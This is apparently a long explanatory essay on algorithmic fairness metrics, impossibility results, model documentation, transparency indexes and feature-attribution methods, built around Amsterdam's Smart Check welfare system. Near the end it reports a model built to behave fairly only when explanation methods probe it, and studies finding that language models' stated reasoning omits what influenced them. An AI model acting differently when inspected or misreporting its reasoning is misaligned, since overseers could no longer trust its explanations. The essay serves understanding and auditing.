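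Anyone who agrees with the Participation Council can still value good practice, because it includes asking whether to build a system at all. The 3D model puts that question at the design stage, but Amsterdam asked it late. Work on Smart Check began in 2019, the Participation Council heard about it in 2021, and elected councillors learned of it in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, one of the councillors, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them. She thought they should have debated what kind of profiling was justified and whether the money would have been better spent on staff to talk to people in person.

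De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Algorithms meant to help people can also go wrong, although this use sounds much safer. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) describes one that the Dutch benefits office uses to find parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, most of them found by the algorithm. In 2025 the national audit office warned that colleagues looking for fraud could read the advisers' notes. The benefits office was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the register.

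### What one case cannot settle

The journalists had unusual access to Smart Check, but European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records. The journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals for groups such as men, women and parents. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have supplied wrong or invented figures, though the journalists saw no sign of this and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. Totals for separate groups also cannot show how the model treated migrant women, so de Zwart's worry about them remains untested.

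More seriously, the city could not fully reproduce its own results. When it repeated parts of the analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they led to the same conclusions.

The accounts also differ on whether the pilot had a proper comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports' technical account says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. If so, the city could no longer compare the model's bias with the caseworkers' on the same applications.

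Even perfect records could not have shown for certain which applications were wrongly flagged, because investigators decided which ones had deserved attention. The city admitted that the labels in its training data were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators cleared women more readily than men, women would appear to be wrongly flagged more often even if the model had treated both alike. The pilot showed the same pattern of bias as the caseworkers' own screening, which may be a coincidence or may partly reflect how investigators judged the cases.

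One failure refutes the claim that thorough practice always produces a fair system, provided the practice was thorough. It cannot show how often such practice fails, and there are few other cases to count. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service based on five years of real decisions, notes that independent evaluations of systems in public use are still comparatively rare. Welfare fraud is also an especially hard place to start, because problems are uncommon, old records are unreliable and a mistaken investigation can frighten someone who is already short of money. The same steps might work better for a system that decides which potholes to repair first.

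## Can practice settle which kind of fairness to aim for?

Amsterdam tested Smart Check for bias by measuring what share of all the people in each group it wrongly flagged. One of the other possible measures would have reversed the verdict on the city's first model. Even a team that tests conscientiously has to decide what to test for, and more testing may not help it decide.

### Five ways to count the same people

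Smart Check could flag an application that had a problem, flag one that was fine, miss a problem, or correctly leave a sound one unflagged. Lighthouse Reports published figures for the first model that show roughly how many of every 1,000 applicants fell into each category.

| Out of 1,000 people | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Problem, flagged | 354 | 209 |
| No problem, flagged | 177 | 137 |
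| Problem, not flagged | 243 | 261 |
| No problem, not flagged | 226 | 393 |

Fairness metrics divide these numbers by one another in different ways.

| Metric | What it measures | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged people, out of everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, out of everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of all flagged people | 33.33% | 39.60% |
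| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of people without a problem | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| True positive rate | Rightly flagged people, out of people with a problem | about 59% | about 44% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch people as measured by the false positive rate, because it flagged 44 per cent of those who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26 per cent of Dutch people who had done nothing wrong. For the same applicants, it was biased against Dutch people as measured by the false discovery rate, because four in ten of its flags on Dutch people were wrong, compared with one in three for everyone else.

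The city chose the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate was more about efficiency than about harm to vulnerable groups. The choice is reasonable, but it can leave blameless people in one group more likely to be flagged than those in another. If the model had wrongly flagged 137 people in every 1,000 in both groups, the city would have called it fair. But only about 403 in every 1,000 non-Dutch people had no problem, compared with 530 in every 1,000 Dutch people. A blameless non-Dutch person would therefore have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, and a blameless Dutch person 26 per cent. Anyone who thinks the burden falls on individuals rather than groups has a reason to prefer the false positive rate.

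The right metric also depends on what happens to the people a system picks out. People flagged by Smart Check were investigated, whereas applicants in the recruiter's top 200 get a chance of a job. In hiring, overlooking someone capable is the mistake that hurts applicants most, so the true positive rate matters more. In the example where software ranks one in ten capable men and three in ten capable women too low, that rate is 90 per cent for men and 70 per cent for women.

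### How the numbers limit one another

These metrics are related because they all depend partly on the base rate, the share of a group that truly has the property being measured. In the Amsterdam figures, about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch and 47 per cent of the Dutch had a problem. Rates this high are very unlikely to be typical of welfare applicants, and presumably reflect how the city selected its test cases.

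Let p be the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who really have a problem, which is one minus the false discovery rate. Out of 1,000 people, 1,000 × p have a problem, and the model flags 1,000 × p × TPR of them. For each of these right flags there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If two flags in three are right, for example, there is half a wrong flag for every right one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the 1,000 × (1 − p) people without a problem gives the false positive rate:

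FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For the non-Dutch, this is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 44 per cent. For the Dutch, it is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 26 per cent. Both match the published rates, but the match only confirms the algebra, because the base rates come from the same figures.

The equation holds for any group and any way of making decisions. Suppose a model's flags are equally reliable for two groups, and the model finds the same share of the problems in each. If the base rates differ, the first term on the right differs between the groups while the other terms are the same, so the false positive rates cannot be equal.

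### What the impossibility results rule out

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true. In the Florida records that ProPublica used, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants had reoffended, so a tool with equally reliable labels had to have unequal error rates of some kind.

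Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ between groups, a yes-or-no prediction cannot give the groups equal positive predictive values, false positive rates and true positive rates all at once. The exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly, since its false positive rate is zero for every group.

A developer can still equalise any two of the three, but doing so may have serious drawbacks. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS's labels stayed equally reliable and its false positive rates were also equal, it would miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended. She thought it might sometimes be better to let the reliability of the labels differ.

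Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no predictions. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means that in each group, about 30 per cent of the people given a 30 per cent risk turn out to have the property being predicted. The second is that people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups. The third is the same requirement for people who lack the property. A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect. This is true whether a person or an algorithm assigns the scores, so Amsterdam could not avoid the problem by going back to caseworkers.

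Neither result covers every combination of metrics. The false positive share is the selection rate multiplied by the false discovery rate. If two groups have the same false positive share and the same false discovery rate, and the model wrongly flags at least some people, their selection rates must also be equal. For instance, a model could flag 200 people out of 1,000 in each group and be wrong about 60 of those 200. All three metrics would then be equal, even if the base rates were 60 and 47 per cent, but the model would find 23 per cent of the problems in the first group and 30 per cent in the second.

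*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, no score can be distributed identically in both groups and also mean the same thing in both. This is consistent with the example, because the theorem's condition covers low scores as well as high ones. In the example, a flag means the same thing in both groups, but 58 per cent of the people the model does not flag in one group have a problem, compared with 41 per cent in the other.

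They also show that when base rates differ, only a score that predicts nothing can satisfy both equal selection rates and equal error rates. The hiring company's lottery would satisfy both, because it gives every applicant a one-in-ten chance, whether or not they are capable.

### Must every improvement make something else worse?

Lighthouse Reports compares fairness testing to whack-a-mole, because reducing bias by one definition will "always" increase it by another. Something like this happened in Amsterdam, where reweighting brought the groups' wrongful flags closer together but made their false discovery rates differ more. The first model's flags were already more reliable for non-Dutch people. If reweighting mostly removed doubtful flags from that group, the remaining ones would have been even more reliable.

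But the theorems do not support the word "always". They rule out removing several gaps completely, but not making them all smaller. Suppose the city had found a better model that flagged 440 of the 1,000 non-Dutch people, 110 of them wrongly, and 400 of the Dutch, 120 wrongly. These numbers are invented but keep the real base rates.

| Metric | First model's gap, in points | Better model, non-Dutch | Better model, Dutch | Better model's gap, in points |
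|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 | 44.0% | 40.0% | 4.0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 11.0% | 12.0% | 1.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 25.0% | 30.0% | 5.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 27.3% | 22.6% | 4.7 |
| True positive rate | 14.8 | 55.3% | 59.6% | 4.3 |

All five gaps shrink. The better model also makes 84 fewer wrong flags across the 2,000 people and finds 47 more problems. A team that believes in whack-a-mole might stop looking for such a model because it assumes any improvement must be an illusion. *Three habits to cultivate when converting ethical AI principles*, by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, recommends collecting better data about the people a system serves badly. This is harder than adjusting the algorithm but can make the system more accurate and more even.

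### How close is close enough?

Few people would insist that error rates match exactly between groups. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if a team accepts small differences in the false positive rate, the true positive rate and the positive predictive value. It finds many possible combinations of the three when the team allows gaps of up to five percentage points and the groups' base rates are less than 20 points apart. Base rates near 50 per cent also help. By these standards, Amsterdam's figures were rather promising, and the invented model above would pass.

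Bell and colleagues then looked at 16 prediction tasks in five real datasets, including exam results, loans and diabetes. A suitable selection of people existed for many of the tasks, but not for others. In one Ukrainian exam, the base rates for girls and boys were only about six points apart, but both were so low that no selection met the conditions.

The experiment was also easier than a developer's job, because the computer already had data on how each person had turned out when it searched for a suitable set of people. The hiring team has to choose applicants before it knows who will do well, so a fair selection may exist that nobody can find from the applications.

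These findings are compatible with the impossibility results. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that their three conditions can be nearly met only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect, and that smaller permitted gaps require base rates closer to equal or predictions closer to perfect. Bell and colleagues show that permitting a gap of five points is often enough to make near-equality possible.

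A system that wrongly flags 5 per cent of blameless people in one group and 10 per cent in another stays within a five-point limit, even though people in the second group are twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. The same gap seems less troubling when the rates are 50 and 55 per cent. A team cannot work out which of these gaps it should tolerate by collecting more data about applicants.

### Does a gap show that something is unfair?

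The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks most of these metrics do not define fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines giving people coins at random, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then assigning the people at random to room A or room B. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. It is hard to imagine a fairer method, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

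In room A, 12 people have coins that land heads 75 per cent of the time, and 8 have coins that land heads 12.5 per cent of the time. In room B, 10 people have 60 per cent coins and 10 have 40 per cent coins. If the coins land heads as often as labelled, 10 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm still misses 1 of the 10 heads in room A and 4 of the 10 in room B, because the coins in room B are harder to predict. Of the eleven proposed fairness criteria Hedden checks, the algorithm violates all except calibration within groups.

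In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that the label on a coin describes that coin, whereas real systems judge people by what other people did. Smart Check, for example, scored applicants by comparing them with past suspects. Viganò and colleagues argue that judging people this way conflicts with their claim to be treated as individuals, so fairness may require something to compensate, such as equal error rates.

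Their reply shows that the coins do not settle what fairness requires of Smart Check, but not that equal error rates are the missing requirement. Hedden's second example is harder to dismiss. If someone randomly assigned borrowers to two rooms, a well-calibrated system for predicting loan defaults could have different error rates in each room without treating anyone unfairly because of their room.

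Unlike room assignment in Hedden's example, nationality and sex can affect which opportunities people get, what their records contain and how closely officials look at them. Hedden accepts this, and accepts that a gap in error rates may be evidence of unfairness even though the gap itself is not unfair. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes a similar view in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), which calls fairness metrics diagnostics that may reveal discrimination and says nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy. On this view, people who find a gap should look for its cause instead of just adjusting the system to remove it.

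Even calibration may not be required everywhere. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating it is unfair in some contexts and not in others, so an example from the courts cannot establish a rule for hiring. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition that keeps some of calibration's appeal and is compatible with equal error rates even in non-trivial cases. Such work may resolve part of the conflict, but a team would still need a reason to adopt the weaker condition.

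Smola and Smola's main theorem is that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a system as fair, because if the two groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will reveal a difference. They count almost any difference in averages as a violation, including many nobody would object to, so they have not shown that every system is unfair in a way that matters. But a checklist can miss problems in practice, as when Amsterdam passed the test it had set itself and overlooked parents, a group it had not thought to check.

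### What if the answers are wrong?

Most of these calculations assume that somebody knows who really had a problem. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued in "Measurement and Fairness" (2021) that developers often cannot observe what they care about, such as a person's ability or risk, and have to infer it from something they can record. They borrowed the term "construct validity" from the social sciences, where it means how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. For example, "stayed two years" is a poor measure of a good employee, because some excellent people leave early when a parent falls ill or a manager bullies them.

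People also disagree about what fairness involves, and equal false positive rates capture at most one part of it. A team can therefore go wrong in two ways, by comparing error rates when something else matters more and by counting things as errors when they were not.

Labels from past decisions make the second mistake likely. Suppose two groups each submit 100 applications, and 30 in each group have a problem. Investigators look harder at the first group, so they find 27 of the problems there and only 18 in the second. A perfect model would flag all 60 problem applications, but judged against the investigators' labels, it would appear to flag three wrongly in the first group and 12 in the second. The team would conclude that the model was biased against the second group. To pass the test, the model would have to copy the investigators' uneven attention.

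Amsterdam had a version of this problem, since its labels recorded whether staff had thought an application worth investigating. COMPAS has a similar problem. Chouldechova points out that courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the data show only who gets caught. In 2015, American police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, comparing the groups' error rates may be misleading.

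The hiring company can compare selection rates without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, but it can't compare true positive rates that way, because they depend on how many capable applicants it rejected. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. The result looked fair by the usual measures, but a disparity of about ten percentage points remained when they tested it with data from audit studies, which typically compare how employers treat matched applicants.

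Accurate labels can also be a bad guide. *Applied and Filtered* mentions research on an algorithm at Austria's public employment service that sorted unemployed people into three tiers, using facts such as their gender and caring duties. If employers avoid hiring mothers, such a system may correctly predict that a mother will take longer to find work. Comparing its predictions with outcomes would not reveal that her prospects are worse because of how employers treat her.

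Finally, a system can treat groups evenly and still work badly. Narayanan writes that, as far as he knows, vendors of automated hiring tools have never let independent auditors check whether the tools predict job performance, though they advertise passing bias audits. He describes one tool that gave the same video interview a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate. If men and women own bookshelves equally often, such a tool might well pass a test that compares their selection rates.

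### Fairness when there is no decision to count

The hiring company could still compare selection rates if it asked a language model to rank its 2,000 applications. But people also use language models to draft references, explain rejections and suggest what salary to ask for, and the answers to these requests are not a simple yes or no. In "The Impossibility of Fair LLMs" (2025), Jacy Reese Anthis, Kristian Lum and colleagues argued that existing technical definitions of fairness either do not extend to general-purpose language models or are unworkable for them, because the models serve so many kinds of people in so many situations.

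Testers can still change one detail and compare the answers. They might ask for salary advice on behalf of a woman and then a man with the same experience, and repeat the test many times, since the model's answers may vary. If the suggested salary is regularly lower for the woman, most people would call that unfair. A slightly warmer tone or a different choice of examples is harder to judge. A good result for salary advice is also only weak evidence that the model would treat women and men fairly when writing job references.

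Sometimes a model ought to give different groups different answers. In "Fairness through Difference Awareness" (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues criticised tests that treat every difference between groups as bias. A model that gave men and women identical advice about breast cancer screening would pass such a test but serve women badly. Testers have to decide which differences are unfair before they can count them, so the value judgement comes even earlier than it did with Smart Check.

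### Who should choose?

A capable statistician could have told Amsterdam whether a gap was larger than chance would explain, which targets were compatible, and how many more blameless people the city would investigate if it insisted on finding more of the mistakes. But she could not have told the city how many needless investigations would be justified to save one person from a debt, because that requires weighing one person's harm against another's.

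Testing may not even be able to identify the groups. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that gave risk scores to more than 250,000 Dutch students. Privacy law can prevent auditors from getting data on students' backgrounds, so Holstege and colleagues used a tool that searches for disparities without it. The tool detected known differences between students with a non-European migration background and other students. They present the results as a starting point for experts to discuss whether the system discriminated, which seems the right way to use them.

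In practice, developers and their managers often make the choice because they work with the figures. Their technical knowledge gives them authority to say that a combination of targets is impossible, but not to decide which target to give up. People also have different stakes in the choice. A blameless applicant wants a low false positive rate. Someone who has made an honest mistake may want the city to find it before the debt grows. A taxpayer may care mostly about the false discovery rate, because false leads waste investigators' time.

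For a city, elected councillors have the best claim to decide which kind of fairness to aim for, after hearing from people on benefits. In Amsterdam, officials had chosen the metric and corrected the model before councillors knew the project existed. Elisabeth IJmker, the councillor who had wanted an earlier debate, says in an article on the Pulitzer Center's website that questions such as what counts as bias are "where politics comes in, or ethics". Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argues that these systems work only when people accept them. That is a practical reason to involve the people affected, in addition to the moral one.

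Councillors can get it wrong too. Most voters are not on benefits, and a majority may be happy for a minority to bear most of the mistakes. Narayanan thinks that how strongly to correct a disparity is unavoidably political, and that people who present it as technical are likely to meet resistance when others notice the values involved. But people can vote only on the options put to them, and some object to the system itself, as the Participation Council did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about being treated worse than others, from non-comparative ones, about being treated badly however others are treated. Perfectly equal error rates would address only the comparative complaints.

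Job applicants cannot vote out a private company's managers, but the company could at least ask some of them which mistakes they mind most. It could also choose its fairness metric and the largest acceptable gap before it sees any results. Otherwise the team may pick whichever metrics make its model look fair, as some developers in the industry studies did. Finally, the company could publish its choice and the reason for it. Amsterdam disclosed its choice, so people who think the city should have protected blameless individuals, rather than averages for whole groups, know which decision to challenge.

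## Does disclosing and explaining a system make it transparent?

Amsterdam published its choice of fairness metric, so its critics could object to that specific choice. Most people who deal with AI systems are told much less. Transparency covers a system, its decisions and the conduct of those who run it. To provide it, organisations document the system, use software to explain its decisions, and disclose what they and the system have done. A company could do much of this and still tell the woman with the two-year employment gap nothing useful.

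### What developers write down

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a model and describes its intended use, limitations and performance for different groups. Datasheets and data cards record where a dataset came from and how it was collected. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) explains that system cards extended the practice to the risks of using a system.

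A good card for the hiring software might tell an employer that the vendor trained it on applications for shop work, never tested it on people over 60, and found that it ranks one in ten capable men and three in ten capable women too low. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) consider the breakdown by group the most useful ethical document a developer can produce, because it lets people who did not build the model see whom it serves badly. An employer who reads it could decide not to buy the software.

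Many developers leave most of the card blank. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They used a program to turn the information it finds on each model's page into a standard record, then scored each record for completeness. On average, the records had 19.5 per cent of the model-card information. About 73 per cent gave a licence and 39 per cent named a dataset. Every record had a description of the model, but few had one with any real content.

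The program may have made the cards look emptier than they are, since it could miss a limitation that a developer explained in an ordinary paragraph. None of the nearly 98,000 models scored above 50 per cent, which suggests that the program or its template was partly at fault. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined only 100 cards from the same site and found them fuller. More than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture and computing requirements, and roughly 60 per cent covered unsuitable uses, but only about 20 per cent covered interpretability. Both studies suggest that developers record the information needed to run a model more fully than the information needed to judge it.

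A complete card can also be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research finding that models performed differently in independent use than their providers had claimed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may present complete reporting as evidence of good testing. For example, a vendor that tested its software on forty applicants could fill in the bias-testing box as completely as one that tested it on forty thousand.

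*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most published system cards describe the model but leave out the rest of the system, such as who can access it and what records it keeps. In the hiring example, the rest of the system includes a recruiter who reads only the top 200 applications, so even a perfect description of the ranking model would not tell the applicant in 201st place that nobody read her application.

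The documents for leading models are also now far longer than the short summary Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. The document for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has about 28,000 words, roughly a third the length of a novel, according to Free Systems' online catalogue *Model Cards*. Researchers and journalists may be glad of the detail, but hardly anyone else will read it.

### Scoring the companies

The best-known attempt to measure how much companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. The index has 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each one it satisfies. One covers how much energy the company used to train its model, and another covers whether it has a policy to protect whistleblowers. The latest edition, *The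 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall of 17 points is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the test between the last two editions. They kept only nine indicators the same, added 55 new ones, and made some of the old ones stricter. A company could once earn a point with a description as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The set of companies also changed.

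Still, there are signs of a real decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 74 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously released. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, gave figures for the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

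IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that how much a company discloses depends mostly on how much it prioritizes disclosure. This is plausible, although IBM may also have fewer secrets that its rivals want. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but have little reason to aim for the top.

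Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, who uses their models, and the effects of that use. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results for. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model did well on a test because it could solve the problems or because it had seen the answers.

Letting people download a model doesn't fill these gaps. Alibaba and DeepSeek release their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but they scored 26 and 32. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. A public consortium in Switzerland has shown that fuller release is possible by publishing a model's weights, data and training code. A researcher could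 use all three to look for bias, but a job applicant would have no use for them.

The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether what it discloses is any good, so a company could earn a point for publishing a whistleblower policy that protects nobody. The scores also partly measure effort, because companies gained almost ten points on average by discussing their first scores with the researchers. But the lowest scores are hard to explain innocently. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for openness in September 2026. She suggests they begin by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model, a figure they already have.

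### Dividing the credit for a decision

A model card describes how a system behaves in general, but the rejected applicant wants to know why it rejected her. Attribution methods are meant to explain a single decision by dividing responsibility for it among the facts the system used. The obvious way to do this is to remove one fact at a time and see whether the decision changes.

Suppose the hiring software screens out anyone who has a gap in employment or who left a job within two years. If an applicant has both features, removing either one wouldn't change the result, because the other would still screen her out. Removing one feature at a time therefore gives neither any credit, even though they were the only reasons she was rejected. *Feature Importance* (2023) notes a related drawback in a common measure of how much a feature matters to a model overall, which depends partly on how closely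 that feature is related to the others.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, deal with this problem by changing every combination of features, so that the method detects when two of them are redundant. The usual way to turn the results into credit for each feature is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing what a team earns among its members. *MinShap* (2026) explains a feature's Shapley value as the average difference the feature makes when it is added, across every possible order of adding the features one by one.

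With two features there are only two orders. Start with an applicant who has neither, whom the software lets through. If the gap comes first, it changes the decision and gets a credit of 1, and the short job then changes nothing and gets 0. If the short job comes first, the credits are the other way round. Each feature averages one half. In symbols, let v be 1 if the software would screen out someone with the features in brackets, and 0 if it would not:

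credit for the gap = ½ × [v(gap) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(short job)] = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The mathematical case for the Shapley value is strong. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that it is the only way of dividing the total that meets a short list of conditions. For example, two features that always make the same difference must get the same credit.

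But a fair division of credit can be poor advice. Imagine a second program that screens out only people who have *both* features. If the gap comes first, it now changes nothing, and the short job gets all the credit. In the other order, the gap gets all the credit. Each feature's average share is still one half.

| The software screens out people with | Credit from removing one feature at a time | Shapley credit | What would have got her through |
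|---|---|---|---|
| either feature | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | having neither |
| both features | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | lacking at least one |

An applicant who learned only that each feature had counted for half could not tell which program had rejected her. She might wait until she has held a job for three years, apply again, and be rejected because of the gap. A counterfactual explanation, like those in the table's last column, would help her more. But it could be true and still leave out the worst reason for the rejection, as with the lender that rejected a woman because of her gender.

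### Explanations that disagree

Removing a feature requires deciding what its absence means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, review the main methods and conclude that none is free of assumptions. If the applicant is compared with someone who has neither of the two features, each feature gets one half. Both get zero if the comparison is with someone the software also screened out, because there is no difference in outcome to divide.

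Sarpong and Commey point out that two standard versions of the Shapley value give the same results only when the features are independent. This matters for discrimination. Suppose the software screens out everyone with a gap and nobody else, and that 30 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men have one. With equal numbers of men and women, it screens out 20 per cent of applicants. A woman with a gap is certain to be screened out, so the explanation has to account for the 80 percentage points between her result and the average.

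One version replaces a feature's value with values from other applicants and measures how the software's output changes. The software doesn't use sex, so sex gets 0 points and the gap gets all 80. The other version measures how much each fact changes the chance of rejection an observer would expect. Learning that an applicant is a woman raises that chance from 20 to 30 per cent, so her sex gets 10 points if it is considered first and none if it is considered second. On average, sex gets 5 points and the gap gets 75. A vendor could correctly use the first version to show that the software ignores sex, and a critic could correctly use the second to show that women are more likely to be rejected.

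Conflicts like this are common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal for which one method showed a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse and another showed it as a reason to lend. When the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

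The samples were small, and the study is several years old. But Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements all at once, so newer software will not remove the need to choose between methods. A team that picks its explanation method after seeing the results can choose the most flattering one, just as it can with fairness metrics.

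A dishonest developer can go further and design a model to mislead the methods used to explain it. Popular attribution methods feed a system many altered versions of a person's data, which often don't resemble any real person's data. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Slack and colleagues built a model that could detect when such a method was being used on it. The model gave fair results only then, so the explanations made it look fair while it could still discriminate against real people.

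One alternative is to use a model simple enough to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, a readable model usually loses little accuracy, and that anyone who says otherwise should have to prove it. Darapaneni and colleagues give the best-known supporting example. A readable model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk, because hospitals had treated them so aggressively that they did well. Experts could see the mistake in the model. If the model had been opaque, doctors might have missed the mistake and sent asthmatic patients home. Amsterdam also chose a readable model, but staff still needed separate tests to find out that it treated groups unequally.

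### Do explanations help people judge?

Krishna and colleagues mention experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, perhaps because they had so much to look at.

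In "Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?" (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI on tasks such as deciding whether a product review was positive. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct. A recruiter who sees reasons beside each ranking may likewise trust the software more without getting better at telling good rankings from bad ones, because both can come with plausible reasons.

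These participants were mostly amateurs doing short online tasks, and a recruiter with twenty years' experience might do better. An applicant also has an advantage over any recruiter because she knows her own history. If the explanation refers to a gap she never had, she can spot the error even from a crude attribution. But she still needs someone to report it to. Darapaneni and colleagues cite the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who point out that an accurate explanation means little to a person who can't use it to object or get something corrected.

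### When a model states its own reasons

A company that uses a language model to rank applications can ask it to explain its rankings, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. These explanations are easier to read than a list of Shapley values, but they are more text generated by the same model and may not describe what produced the answer.

"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tests whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent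 of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

Another experiment is closer to the hiring example. In "Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability" (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had language models choose which applicants to interview. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company, the models favoured women over men and Black applicants over white ones, and interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent. Anyone who only read the models' reasoning could have missed the bias. The researchers found it by changing details that signalled an applicant's race or sex and comparing the decisions.

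Researchers can sometimes look inside a model to see why its account of how it reached an answer is wrong. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had probably learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, separately from learning to add.

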